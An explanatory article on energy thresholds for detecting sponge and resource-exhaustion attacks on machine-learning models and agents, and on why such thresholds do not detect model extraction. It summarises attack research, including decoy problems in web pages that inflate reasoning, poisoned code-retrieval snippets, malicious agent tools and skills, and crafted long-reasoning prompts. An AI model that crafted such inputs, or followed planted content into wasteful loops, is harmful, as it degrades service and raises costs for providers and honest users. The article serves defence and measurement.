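# Energy thresholds for detecting resource-exhaustion attacks and model extraction

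## What are energy thresholds meant to detect?

An energy threshold is a limit on the energy that a machine-learning service will use on one request. The operator measures how much energy ordinary requests need, sets the limit above most of those measurements, and stops or flags any request that exceeds it. Researchers proposed the idea in 2020 as a defence against inputs built to waste a model's computation. Energy thresholds are also sometimes mentioned as a way to detect model extraction, a separate problem in which a different kind of attacker copies a model by querying it.

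### What a request costs

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a large body of data. Inference is running the trained model on one input to get an output, such as a translated sentence, a label for a photograph or a chatbot's reply. The operator pays for inference every time someone uses the service.

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words usually need only one token. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the paper that proposed the threshold, gives the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which a typical English vocabulary splits into four tokens. With one letter mistyped, the word is still sixteen characters long but becomes seven tokens, so the model has more to process.

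The answer usually matters more than the question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, describe inference in a language model as two stages. The model first processes the whole prompt in a single pass. It then writes its output one token at a time, with another full pass for every token, so the cost of a reply grows roughly in line with its length. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, add the working to the bill. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the provider's cost for one request as

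cost ≈ κ × (prompt tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the cost of handling one token, with computation, memory and energy all included. Suppose a prompt of 50 tokens sets off 10,000 tokens of reasoning and an answer of 450. The request costs 10,500κ, and the part that the user typed accounts for less than half of one per cent of it.

Power, energy and latency are easy to mix up. Power is the rate at which hardware uses electricity, in watts. Energy is the total it uses, in joules, and equals power multiplied by time: a chip that draws 250 watts for two seconds uses 500 joules. Shumailov and colleagues split the power into a static part, which the chip draws simply because it is on, and a dynamic part, which rises with activity:

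energy = (static power + dynamic power) × time

An input can therefore increase energy use by keeping the hardware busy for longer, by making it busier while it runs, or both. Latency, the time a user waits between sending a request and getting the answer, tends to rise with energy use, but time spent in a queue adds latency and uses almost no energy. Operators often record latency or token counts as proxy measures, because these are easier to measure than energy itself.

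### Making the provider pay

In a resource-exhaustion attack, someone makes a system use so much energy, time or computation that the service degrades or its costs rise. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as an attack on availability, meaning other people's ability to get timely and reliable access to the service. According to NIST, the attacker needs only query access, which means submitting inputs and receiving outputs, much as any customer does. Shumailov and colleagues named inputs crafted for this purpose "sponge examples" because they soak up energy.

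The goal of a resource-exhaustion attack depends on the target. An attack on a phone or battery-powered sensor aims to drain the battery, while an attack on a cloud service may aim to cause an outage or run up a large bill for someone else. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), known for its lists of common software risks, calls attacks that aim to run up the bill "denial of wallet" in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*.

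How much of an attack's cost falls on the provider depends on pricing. A customer who pays by the token pays for at least part of the waste, but Liu and colleagues point out that when a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, the provider absorbs nearly all of the extra cost. Even with replies limited to 32,000 tokens, malicious requests in their simulation made up 10 per cent of traffic and took 64.3 per cent of total computing time, while throughput for honest users fell by roughly half. If that 10 per cent is a share of requests, each malicious one used about sixteen times as much computing time as an honest one. A provider's real mix of traffic could look quite different.

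In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) stress that latency attacks can leave a model's predictions unchanged, often by design. An operator who monitors only output accuracy may therefore miss an attack, which is a good reason to monitor energy use as well.

A resource-exhaustion attack on a model resembles an ordinary denial-of-service attack, but the damage comes from the work each request triggers rather than the number of requests. An ordinary attack floods a website with traffic to use up its bandwidth or connections. Defenders respond by limiting how many requests each sender may make and by filtering out oversized or malformed ones. A request that exhausts a model's resources can be short and well formed, so it passes those filters. Gu and colleagues compare it to an older attack on conventional software, in which the attacker chooses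 text that makes a pattern-matching routine run for an extremely long time.

Li and colleagues measured the difference on a private server with 16 accelerators (the specialised chips that run large models). When they sent five crafted requests a minute, throughput fell to as little as 1 per cent of its normal level, latency rose by up to a hundred times, and in the worst cases the service failed completely. They describe a limit of ten requests a minute as typical of commercial services, so the attacker used half the allowance. A big provider runs far more hardware, so doing the same damage there would take many accounts, but each account could still stay under its own limit. Shumailov and colleagues had already concluded in 2020 that rate limits are not enough, because a sponge example raises the consumption per request without changing the rate of requests.

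Searching for such inputs can be easier to detect than using them. When Shumailov and colleagues tested Microsoft's Azure translation service, they sent inputs of only 50 characters, one at a time, and the slowest took about six thousand times as long as normal text. Their experiments and testing used around 200,000 queries in total. An operator might well notice that many queries, but an attacker can search on a different model, because sponge examples found on one model often work on another, though less effectively.

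### Copying the model

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it and training another model on the answers. When the answers come from a language model, people usually call this distillation. NIST defines extraction more broadly, as any attempt to get information about a model, including its architecture or its weights (the numbers set during training), and classifies it under privacy. The narrower sense matters here because this kind of copying requires querying the service many times.

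Training a leading model takes a great deal of computation and data, and copying one lets an attacker avoid much of that expense. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), adds that a thief might sell the copy or use it to prepare further attacks, such as finding inputs that fool the original or inferring what was in its training data.

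According to Kiribuchi and colleagues, an attacker copying a model must send "massive queries to the model". Each query can be an ordinary question of the kind that thousands of customers ask, and the attacker has reason to keep it that way, since useful answers serve as training data. Wasted computation brings the attacker no benefit and costs money on a pay-per-token service.

Distillation also has legitimate uses, and developers routinely train small, inexpensive models on the outputs of their own large ones. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish model extraction from legitimate distillation by intent and authorisation, and they note that many providers forbid distillation in their terms of service. Power measurements cannot reveal intent or authorisation.

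### From a measurement to a limit

To set a threshold, the operator first runs natural inputs, the kind that ordinary users send, through the model and records how much energy each one uses. The operator then chooses a limit based on this baseline distribution. Once the service is live, software measures the energy use of each request and acts when one exceeds the limit. Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring the baseline before deployment and returning an error message when a request exceeds the limit. Kiribuchi and colleagues also suggest switching to simpler processing. Either way, the system usually cannot know a request's full energy use in advance, so an attacker can still use energy up to the limit on each request.

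The last step can serve two purposes that are often confused. The first is to stop a request that has used its allowance. The system can do this without knowing whether the sender is a saboteur or a student with a hard problem. The second is to accuse the sender, by treating the high reading as evidence of an attack and then suspending the account or opening an investigation. An accusation needs much better evidence, because losing an account harms an honest user more than losing one answer.

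We can judge how good the evidence is by counting requests. The figures below are invented and describe a day when a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of which are attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of honest requests that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Even with a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate, precision here is only 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 per cent.

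Precision is low in this example because attacks are rare, so 1 per cent of the many honest requests far outnumbers 90 per cent of the few attacks. The detector itself may be sound. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were attacks and the two rates stayed the same, precision would rise to about 48 per cent. A detector's precision therefore depends on how common attacks are, which the operator seldom knows, and a published detection rate is of little use without the false-positive rate.

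The table counts requests, but an operator who wants to accuse someone has to judge an account, or perhaps an hour of its activity. Even if the false-flag rate per request is small, a user who sends many requests can have a high chance of being flagged. If each legitimate request had an independent 1 per cent chance of being falsely flagged, a user who sent a hundred would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag.

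### Which attacker the threshold was for

Shumailov and colleagues proposed the threshold as a defence against sponge examples. They had measured a large gap in energy use between natural inputs and these crafted ones, so a limit set within that gap would stop the sponge examples. They did not propose it as a defence against model extraction. Kiribuchi and colleagues also treat the two attacks separately in their guide. They list cut-off thresholds among the remedies for attacks on energy and latency, but for extraction they recommend other measures, such as returning less detail in each answer and monitoring the pattern of queries.

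OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption groups service disruption, runaway bills and model cloning together because all three depend on an application letting users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences. OWASP (2026) issued a new edition of its list in August 2026, and unbounded consumption remains on it, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The grouping is sensible advice for someone building an application, since a quota on each user hinders both sabotage and copying.

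Although the two attacks exploit the same weakness, they need not produce the same pattern of energy use. A resource-exhaustion attack has to send requests that consume a lot of resources, and a threshold on the energy of single requests is designed to detect these. Model extraction takes many requests, but none of them has to be resource-intensive. The claim that the threshold also detects extraction therefore needs to be supported separately by measurements showing that extraction queries use a different amount of energy from legitimate customers' queries.

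## Why do some inputs cost a model far more energy than others?

An energy threshold can only catch inputs that use clearly more energy than ordinary ones, and some models use nearly the same amount for every input. A typical image classifier scales or crops every picture to the same dimensions and then runs the same calculations on it, so a sharp photograph and a screen of static take nearly the same energy to process. A translation model's energy use can vary much more, even between sentences with the same number of characters, because it depends on how the text splits into tokens and how long the translation is.

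Shumailov and colleagues define the energy gap as the difference between average and worst-case performance for inputs of the same size. Holding size fixed matters because anyone can waste computation by sending a longer document, and an ordinary length limit deals with that. Gu and colleagues reserve "worst-case" for a proven maximum, since most studies find only the most energy-intensive input their search reached. The true gap may therefore be wider than the published one.

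### Which part of the energy an input can change

The previous section gave the formula energy = (static power + dynamic power) × time. Shumailov and colleagues break the dynamic part down further:

dynamic power = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the activity ratio, meaning the share of the chip that switches during each clock cycle, C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. The chip's design fixes C, and its power management sets V and f, so an input can directly raise energy only by increasing activity or making the job take longer. An input can also heat the chip, which increases static power and may make the hardware lower its clock frequency to cool down. In the experiments, this slowdown lengthened the job so much that total energy rose.

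Activity and time both depend on how many arithmetic operations an input requires and how often the chip fetches numbers from memory. Fetching uses much more energy than arithmetic. For a simulated chip, the researchers assumed 1,950 picojoules to fetch one 32-bit number from main memory and 3.7 picojoules for a multiplication, so one fetch uses as much energy as about 500 multiplications.

Language models use more energy on some inputs mainly because they take longer to process them. In one translation test, the crafted inputs took 24 times as long as natural text and used 28 times the energy, so average power rose by only about 15 per cent. Latency can therefore be a fair proxy for energy when a request runs alone on the hardware.

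### Text that grows inside the model

The mistyped "Athazagoraphobia" of the previous section went from four tokens to seven without getting any longer on the page. Liu and colleagues describe the cost of processing a prompt of L tokens as growing with

L × d² + L² × d

where d is the number of values that the model uses to represent each token, typically thousands. The first term covers the calculations that the model performs on each token separately. The second covers attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. In a short prompt L is far smaller than d, so the first term dominates and seven tokens cost about 75 per cent more than four. In very long prompts the squared term takes over, and doubling the tokens then comes close to quadrupling the cost.

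The model writes its output until it produces a special end token or reaches a limit that the operator has set, and the length of the input does not determine when that happens. For n output tokens after a prompt of L tokens, the cost grows with

n × d² + n × L × d + n² × d

The energy a model uses rises in proportion to the number of output tokens at first, then faster once the output is long, because the model has to process all the preceding text to generate each new token.

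NMTSloth, a study of translation models described by Gu and colleagues, found that 1,370 of 1,455 public models had a maximum output of between 500 and 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. Changing a single character or token of the input raised CPU energy use by 86 to 3,052 per cent.

Shumailov and colleagues measured both effects in 2020, on models that are now old. For each task, they compared natural text, random strings and sponge examples of the same size on a GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card. They found the sponge examples with an evolutionary search, which starts with a random pool of inputs and repeatedly keeps and recombines those that use the most energy.

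On CoLA, a task in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, sponge examples of size 15 used 1.11 times the energy of natural text (3.17 joules against 2.87). On one English–German translator, sponge examples of the same size used 27.84 times as much (239 joules against 8.6). The CoLA model always gives a single label, so a sponge example can only increase the work of processing the input, while on the translator it can also make the output longer.

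The random strings help separate the two effects. On CoLA, with inputs of size 50, they used 1.86 times the natural energy, compared with 2.06 times for the sponge examples, so unfamiliar text accounts for most of the increase. On the English–German translator, random strings reached only 1.55 times, and the rest of the 27.84 times probably came from longer output. The pattern is not consistent across tasks. An English–French translator reached only 4.32 times, while WSC, a task about what a pronoun refers to, reached 26.64 times at size 50 even though it involves no translation.

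Those figures are also for an attacker who can see inside the model. Inputs tailored to one translator with full access raised its GPU energy to about 41 times the natural level. When the researchers took inputs found on that translator and ran them on three others, GPU energy rose to between 1.75 and 2.81 times the natural level. A threshold that easily stops tailored inputs could therefore miss inputs made for a different model.

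The researchers had no access to the model behind Microsoft's Azure translator, so they searched for slow inputs using only response time. The slowest took up to 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for natural text, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. Four separate searches all found slow inputs.

The factor of 6,000 refers to response time. The researchers could not measure energy on Microsoft's hardware, but they inferred from their other experiments that it had probably also risen by a factor of thousands. An unusually low baseline may have inflated the factor of 6,000, since natural text took more than 50 milliseconds on their own GPU. They suspected that Azure reused stored answers for inputs it had already processed, which may have shortened the ordinary response times. Even so, 6 seconds is a long time to respond to 50 characters.

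### Work that a network normally skips

Many networks set negative intermediate values to zero. Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so some specialised chips skip those operations to save energy. When an input produces fewer zeros, the chip skips fewer operations and uses more energy. Energy use rises roughly in line with the share of non-zero values, up to the amount the chip would use if it skipped nothing.

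For image classifiers this ceiling is low. Shumailov and colleagues estimated that skipping zeros cut the energy ResNet-18 used on natural photographs by about 13 per cent, so an input that removed the entire saving could add only about 15 per cent. Across seven image models they achieved increases of 1 to 3 per cent. They used a simulated chip because the differences were too small to observe reliably on a GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that found an increase of at most about 3 per cent and could not reproduce the original results. They add that ordinary GPU software generally does not skip scattered zeros. There would therefore be almost no increase for an energy threshold to detect on such a classifier.

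Spiking neural networks have a wider gap. Their artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, called spikes, and on hardware designed for them a neuron that does not fire uses almost no energy. Energy use therefore grows in proportion to the number of spikes, weighted by how many connections each one travels along. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 with individually tailored inputs, while the network's answer stayed the same in at least 98 per cent of cases. A single fixed pattern, laid over every input, multiplied it by only 1.09 to 1.24. They converted operations into energy using a published figure for Intel's Loihi chip and did not measure the chip itself. An increase of 9 per cent would be very hard to detect in one reading, but it could still drain the battery of a sensor that runs all day.

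A multi-exit network can skip whole layers because it has small classifiers partway through and stops at the first one whose confidence is high enough. Ambiguous inputs therefore tend to pass through more layers than easy ones and use more energy, up to the amount needed to run the full network. If ordinary inputs use 40 per cent of the full network's computation on average, no input can use more than 2.5 times that average.

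The damage can be larger when a model's layers are split between a small device and the cloud. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on such a model, called DeepSloth, that forced at least 96 per cent of inputs onto the cloud part. Average latency rose from 0.5 milliseconds to about 11 on one image dataset and from 7.4 to about 11 on another. Sending data to the cloud adds to latency, so these ratios are a poor guide to the energy used for computation.

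### Object detectors and candidate boxes

An object detector, such as one that finds pedestrians for a self-driving car, first proposes many overlapping boxes that might contain something. A second step, non-maximum suppression, compares the boxes and removes duplicates. With n boxes there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the work in this step grows roughly with the square of n. An attacker can change an image so that the detector proposes thousands of boxes around nothing.

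One such attack, Groundswell, raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the number of possible pairs from about 5,000 to about 180 million. Total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because GPUs compare many boxes at once and the rest of the detector takes as long as before. Gu and colleagues report that under that version of the attack, the detector found only 18 per cent of the objects it had found before, so accuracy checks would probably reveal the attack sooner than an energy meter.

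Fixed limits inside the software restrict these attacks further. The YOLOv5 detector passes at most 25,000 boxes to the second step, and the newer YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four published attacks and found that they did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes. They also calculated that no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds when the second step runs on a GPU.

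The surplus boxes can also create more work in later stages. Vehicles often pass detections to a tracker, which matches each new box against every object it is already following, so the work grows with the number of boxes multiplied by the number of tracked objects. False objects stay in the tracker's memory for several frames and add to the matching work in each one. The SlowTrack attack made the tracking step take 454 times as long on average, and the whole camera system 28 times as long. The whole-system figure is the relevant kind for an operator who measures energy per request.

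### How the ordinary request sets the ratio

Studies of language models usually report an amplification factor, the resources used by an attack input divided by those used by comparable natural inputs. Gu and colleagues recommend using the median of a matched set of natural inputs as the denominator. Many attacks make the model generate text until it reaches the output limit. The factor then depends largely on where the operator set that limit and how short ordinary answers are, neither of which the attacker controls.

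A recent experiment on code-writing assistants shows how strong this effect is. These assistants often retrieve similar code from a library and add it to the prompt. In *DRAINCODE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted snippets in the library that made the model keep writing unnecessary functions after it had finished the useful part. They capped output at 1,024 tokens and measured GPU energy on two sets of programming tasks, RepoEval and Odex. The table gives the average energy in joules with clean and poisoned libraries.

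| Model | RepoEval, clean | RepoEval, poisoned | Odex, clean | Odex, poisoned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeekCoder-7B | 3,350 | 8,532 | 734 | 8,086 |
| CodeQwen-7B | 5,511 | 8,227 | 472 | 7,547 |
| InternLM2-7B | 5,007 | 8,014 | 2,440 | 8,854 |
| Llama3-8B | 4,035 | 8,116 | 610 | 8,007 |

The poisoned figures all lie between about 7,500 and 8,900 joules because the output limit keeps them in that range, but the clean figures differ by a factor of nearly twelve. The same attack therefore raises CodeQwen-7B's energy use by 49 per cent on one set of tasks and by 1,500 per cent on the other. The paper's abstract gives 49 per cent as the largest increase, but it is the smallest of the eight. Longer running time again explains the rise. On Odex, CodeQwen-7B averaged about 190 watts on clean requests and 210 on poisoned ones, but ran for over fourteen times as long on the poisoned ones.

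A limit of 6,000 joules would separate every clean average in the table from every poisoned one, but individual requests vary around those averages. Attacks also raise energy use much less when the attacker does not have the exact model. When Wang and colleagues built their snippets on other models and used them against DeepSeekCoder-7B on RepoEval, energy use rose by only 24 to 38 per cent, to at most about 4,600 joules.

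In this attack, an honest programmer sends the energy-intensive request. Whoever poisoned the library may never contact the service, so an operator who suspended accounts for high energy use would punish the victim.

### Long reasoning

The tokens in a reasoning model's trace count towards n in the formula for output computation. A trace ten times as long needs ten times as much of the computation that is fixed per token, and about a hundred times as much for attention between the trace's own tokens.

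Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways in which generation runs too long. In what they call overthinking, the text stays on the task and would end normally, but much of it is unnecessary. In unbounded drift, the output loops or wanders off the task, and the normal stopping behaviour breaks down. A monitor can look for the repetition in loops, but overthinking is harder to detect because it looks much like legitimate work on a hard problem. Overthinking also happens without an attacker, as when some reasoning models produce long, redundant working for a sum as simple as 2 + 3.

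Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that set off very long reasoning. Across ten models, including the commercial systems Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the prompts produced an average of 18,759 output tokens. That was six to seven times as many as ordinary queries produced, which implies an ordinary average of roughly 2,700 to 3,100. They also report that the output was 286.7 times as long as the attacker's prompt, a ratio that matters to an attacker who wants a large effect from a small message. Setting a detection threshold requires the comparison with ordinary queries instead.

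The energy-intensive problem can also come from a third party. Gu and colleagues describe OverThink, an attack that places decoy problems in public content such as a web page. An application that reads the page while answering an unrelated question generates up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens but still answers correctly, so the user notices at most a delay.

### Agents that keep calling tools

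An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and uses outside tools, such as a search engine or a file reader, along the way. After each tool call the software adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole of it. If a task starts with c tokens of context and every step adds a more, then after s steps the model has read

s × c + a × s(s − 1)/2

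tokens in total. With a starting context of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 added per step, ten steps come to 145,000 tokens and twenty steps to 390,000. Providers can avoid recomputing some of this by storing intermediate results, but the reading cost still grows faster than the number of steps.

Output also adds up across the steps of a task. A limit of M tokens applies to each run of the model, so a task with s steps can produce up to s × M tokens. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, exploited this with a malicious tool that required a series of long, pointless messages before it returned its real result. They tested six models on 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per run. On one collection, the average output of Llama-3.3-70B rose from 260 tokens per query to 81,830, about five times the limit for a single run. Under attack,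 96.2 per cent of queries still ended in a correct answer, compared with 98.1 per cent with the normal tool.

Across all the models, output rose by a factor of 65 to 658 and energy by a factor of 100 to 560. These are among the largest energy increases on record for a language model, partly because the researchers used a simulator with simple tasks that each needed one tool call, and because the model with the largest increase normally wrote only 87 tokens per query.

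Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tested a very similar attack on a complete installation of OpenClaw, an agent that users extend with add-ons called skills, using paid access to three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The median number of input tokens rose by 2.74 to 16.40 times, far less than the increases in the simulator. The figures are not directly comparable, because the simulator study counted the tokens models wrote and *Clawdrain* counted the tokens they read. A real agent also has a higher baseline, because it rereads its system instructions and the description of every installed skill at each step, even during harmless tasks. Some of the models wrote a short script to produce the long messages, which reduced the waste but did not eliminate it. Some runs that failed to finish the task were also expensive.

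Dong and Lu did not measure energy. Reading a token generally takes less energy than writing one, so energy use in their tests could have risen by more or less than the token counts did. Their results show that the extra tokens build up over many runs of the model, each of which can be unremarkable by itself. A threshold on single runs could therefore miss the attack, so an operator would have to add up the energy of the whole task and compare it with a baseline for whole tasks.

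## How is a threshold set from natural inputs, and what does it catch?

Setting a threshold means choosing how far above the baseline to put it. A low threshold stops many legitimate requests, while a high one lets attackers waste more energy. The proposal for energy thresholds leaves this choice to the operator.

### The 2020 proposal and later guidance

Shumailov and colleagues briefly proposed measuring the energy use of natural inputs before deployment, setting a cut-off, and returning an error for any input that exceeds it. They did not say how far above natural energy use the cut-off should be, and they reported no false-positive or detection rate. Their language-model results give operators good reason to expect a usable gap between natural and attack inputs on some models, but don't show how many legitimate requests a particular limit would block.

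Shumailov and colleagues expected a cut-off to be enough in many cases where the attacker wants to drain a battery. They were more cautious about systems that must respond in real time, such as the cameras of a self-driving car, because a car that gets an error message still needs to know what is in front of it. For these, they recommended designing for worst-case performance, with a fallback if necessary, such as slowing to a stop in the lane while alerting the driver.

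Their account of the attack soon entered official reference works. They worked with Microsoft to add sponge examples to a catalogue of machine learning attacks maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. NIST's glossary defines *energy-latency attack* in almost the same words as the 2020 paper.

Kiribuchi and colleagues' 2025 guide repeats the advice to use an energy threshold, but like the original paper, it gives no method for choosing the limit and no error rates. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) does not count the threshold as a defence. The only proposed defence it lists is DefQ, which coarsens image data before it reaches the model.

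### Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

The simplest rule uses two summary figures from the baseline, the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the costs spread around the mean:

limit = mean + k × standard deviation

The operator chooses k, often 3. If the energy used by natural inputs follows a bell curve, 0.135 per cent of them exceed the limit when k = 3, so a service with 100,000 honest requests a day would wrongly flag about 135 of them.

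The energy a language model uses per request seldom follows a bell curve. Most replies are short and a few are very long, so the distribution has a long tail at the high end. Suppose the median request uses 1,000 joules and the logarithm of the energy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is then 1,649 joules and the standard deviation 2,161, which gives a limit of 8,132 joules. About 1.8 per cent of legitimate requests exceed it, which produces 1,800 false flags a day, compared with 135 for the same formula and the same k when the energy itself follows a bell curve.

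The error is even larger for some other distributions. If the operator knows only the mean and standard deviation, the strongest possible guarantee is that at most 1/(1 + k²) of natural inputs exceed the limit, which is 10 per cent for k = 3. Guaranteeing 1 per cent would take a k of about 10, which would set the limit so high that many attacks would stay below it.

A few extreme values can also raise the limit. Suppose 990 natural requests use 100 joules each and another ten use 10,000. The mean is 199 joules, the standard deviation is 985 and the limit is 3,154. The system flags all ten high-energy natural requests, while an attacker's request can use 31 times as much energy as an ordinary one without being flagged.

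### An empirical quantile

Operators can avoid assumptions about the shape of the distribution by sorting natural inputs by energy use and setting the threshold at a quantile, such as the 99th percentile. In the example with a median of 1,000 joules, the 99th percentile is about 10,200 joules and the 99.9th is about 22,000. Raising the threshold from the first to the second cuts false positives to a tenth but roughly doubles the energy an attack can use unnoticed.

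TrackShield, a defence described by Gu and colleagues, uses this rule to protect object trackers against the SlowTrack attack. Its developers counted how many objects reached each stage of the tracker in ordinary video and set each stage's limit at the 99th percentile. TrackShield discards objects above the limit instead of returning an error. On a small computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles, these limits alone cut tracking time under attack from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds. The developers tested TrackShield only against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

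TrackShield also has an adjustable anomaly detector, based partly on how far counts stray from their median, which a few extreme values barely move. With no attack under way, a cautious setting lowered a standard tracking accuracy score by 0.97 points. The most aggressive setting lowered it from 57.19 to 14.70, seriously harming ordinary use.

Estimating a quantile near the top of the distribution takes a large sample, because the estimate depends on the few inputs in the tail. A baseline of 1,000 inputs has about ten above the true 99th percentile and about one above the 99.9th. The number in the tail varies from sample to sample by roughly its square root, so setting a false-positive rate to within about 10 per cent of its value takes about 100 inputs in the tail. That requires a baseline of 10,000 inputs for a rate of 1 per cent and 100,000 for a rate of 0.1 per cent.

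Output limits cause another problem for operators who use token counts as a proxy for energy. If more than 1 per cent of replies to natural inputs reach the output limit, the 99th percentile is the limit itself. No reply can exceed it, so a threshold set there never flags anything.

### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction is a branch of statistics that turns a sample of past values into a limit with a known error rate. To use it here, the operator picks the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α, and sorts the costs of n natural inputs. The limit is the cost in position

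⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 999 inputs and α = 1 per cent, the limit is the 990th smallest cost.

If a new honest request comes from the same source as the 999 in the baseline, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the limit only if it takes one of the top ten places, and the chance of that is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. This bound holds for any shape of distribution, including one with a long tail.

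With large samples the conformal limit is almost the same as the empirical quantile. The difference matters in small samples, where the formula can give a position beyond the end of the list, which means the data cannot support the promised rate. To avoid this, the operator needs at least 99 natural inputs for α = 1 per cent and at least 999 for 0.1 per cent.

The guarantee holds on average over all the baselines the operator might have collected, so the true false-positive rate for any one baseline can be higher or lower than α. With 999 inputs and α = 1 per cent, it falls between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent for 95 per cent of baselines. With the minimum of 99 inputs, that range widens to 0.03–3.7 per cent.

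The guarantee also fails if honest requests stop resembling past ones, for example because customers start using the service for longer tasks. Even when it holds, it covers only honest requests, so a limit with a controlled false-positive rate may catch every attack or none, depending on how much energy the attacks use.

Whichever rule the operator chooses, the simplest check is to keep some natural inputs out of the baseline and count how many exceed the limit. If none of 300 inputs exceeds it, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 inputs, none of which exceeds the limit.

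### Limits for the 2020 language models

Shumailov and colleagues published means and standard deviations for the energy use of their simulated chip, but they did not calculate any limits. The limits below apply the mean-plus-three rule to their figures, all in millijoules. The simulator always gives the same reading for the same input, so the standard deviations presumably reflect differences between inputs rather than measurement noise.

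| Task and input size | Natural mean ± standard deviation | Mean-plus-three limit | Random-text mean | Sponge mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoLA, 15 | 504.93 ± 1.07 | 508.14 | 566.58 | 583.56 |
| WSC, 15 | 510.84 ± 8.84 | 537.36 | 1,008.59 | 2,454.89 |
| WSC, 50 | 716.96 ± 223.75 | 1,388.21 | 5,093.42 | 10,192.41 |
| English–French, 15 | 1,793.84 ± 356.29 | 2,862.71 | 4,961.56 | 8,494.36 |
| English–German (2016), 15 | 1,571.59 ± 301.69 | 2,476.66 | 2,476.18 | 48,446.29 |
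| English–German (2018), 15 | 1,624.05 ± 352.99 | 2,683.02 | 2,318.50 | 49,617.68 |
| English–Russian, 15 | 1,897.19 ± 607.30 | 3,719.09 | 5,380.20 | 47,931.11 |

On the 2016 English–German translator, the limit is 1,571.59 + 3 × 301.69 = 2,476.66 millijoules. The average sponge example uses about 20 times that much, so stopping it at the limit would save 95 per cent of its energy. A limit several times higher would still separate the sponge examples from natural text, so the choice of rule for setting the limit hardly matters for tailored attacks on this model.

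Random text, however, averages 2,476.18 millijoules, which is 58 per cent above the natural average but still just under the limit. An attacker could raise energy use by more than half with meaningless strings that take no effort to design, and many of them would stay under the limit. The random-text average is also below the limit on the 2018 translator, but above it for the other tasks in the table.

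How much an attack increases energy use is therefore a poor guide to whether a threshold will catch it. On CoLA, the grammar task, sponge examples use only 16 per cent more energy than natural text. Their mean is still well above the limit, about 73 standard deviations above the natural mean, because natural sentences all use nearly the same amount of energy. Translations vary much more in length, so their limit has to be set further above the natural mean.

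The limit should also depend on input size. On WSC, the pronoun task, random text of size 15 averages 1,009 millijoules, which is nearly twice the limit for natural text of the same size but below the limit for natural text of size 50. An operator who used the higher limit for every request would miss much of the short random text. It is better to set a separate limit for each range of input sizes, or to divide each request's energy use by the usual figure for its size before applying a rule. Each range then needs its own baseline, which adds to the number of natural inputs required.

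The sponge averages in the table are for examples tailored to each model. Examples that Shumailov and colleagues transferred from the 2016 English–German translator to other models come much closer to the limits. On the simulated chip, they averaged 3,648 millijoules for English–French, 2,909 for the 2018 English–German model and 3,875 for English–Russian. These averages exceed the table's limits by only 27, 8 and 4 per cent, so a fair number of individual inputs could fall below the limits. The comparison is rough because natural text in that experiment used 7 to 19 per cent less energy than in the table, and limits based on it might have been lower.

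### From averages to detection rates

The system can miss some attacks when their average energy is above the limit and catch some when it is below, because a mean and standard deviation do not determine how many individual inputs exceed the limit.

The random text on the 2016 English–German translator shows how much can be missing. Its standard deviation is 1,586.95 millijoules. Two very different sets of strings would match both published figures:

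- If 10 per cent of the strings used 7,237 millijoules and the rest 1,947, the threshold would catch 10 per cent.
- If 60 per cent used 3,772 millijoules and the rest 533, it would catch 60 per cent.

Neither set is realistic, but the published figures are consistent with any detection rate between those two. The real distribution probably has a long tail, since a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation would give some strings negative energy use. If so, fewer than half of the strings are likely to exceed the limit.

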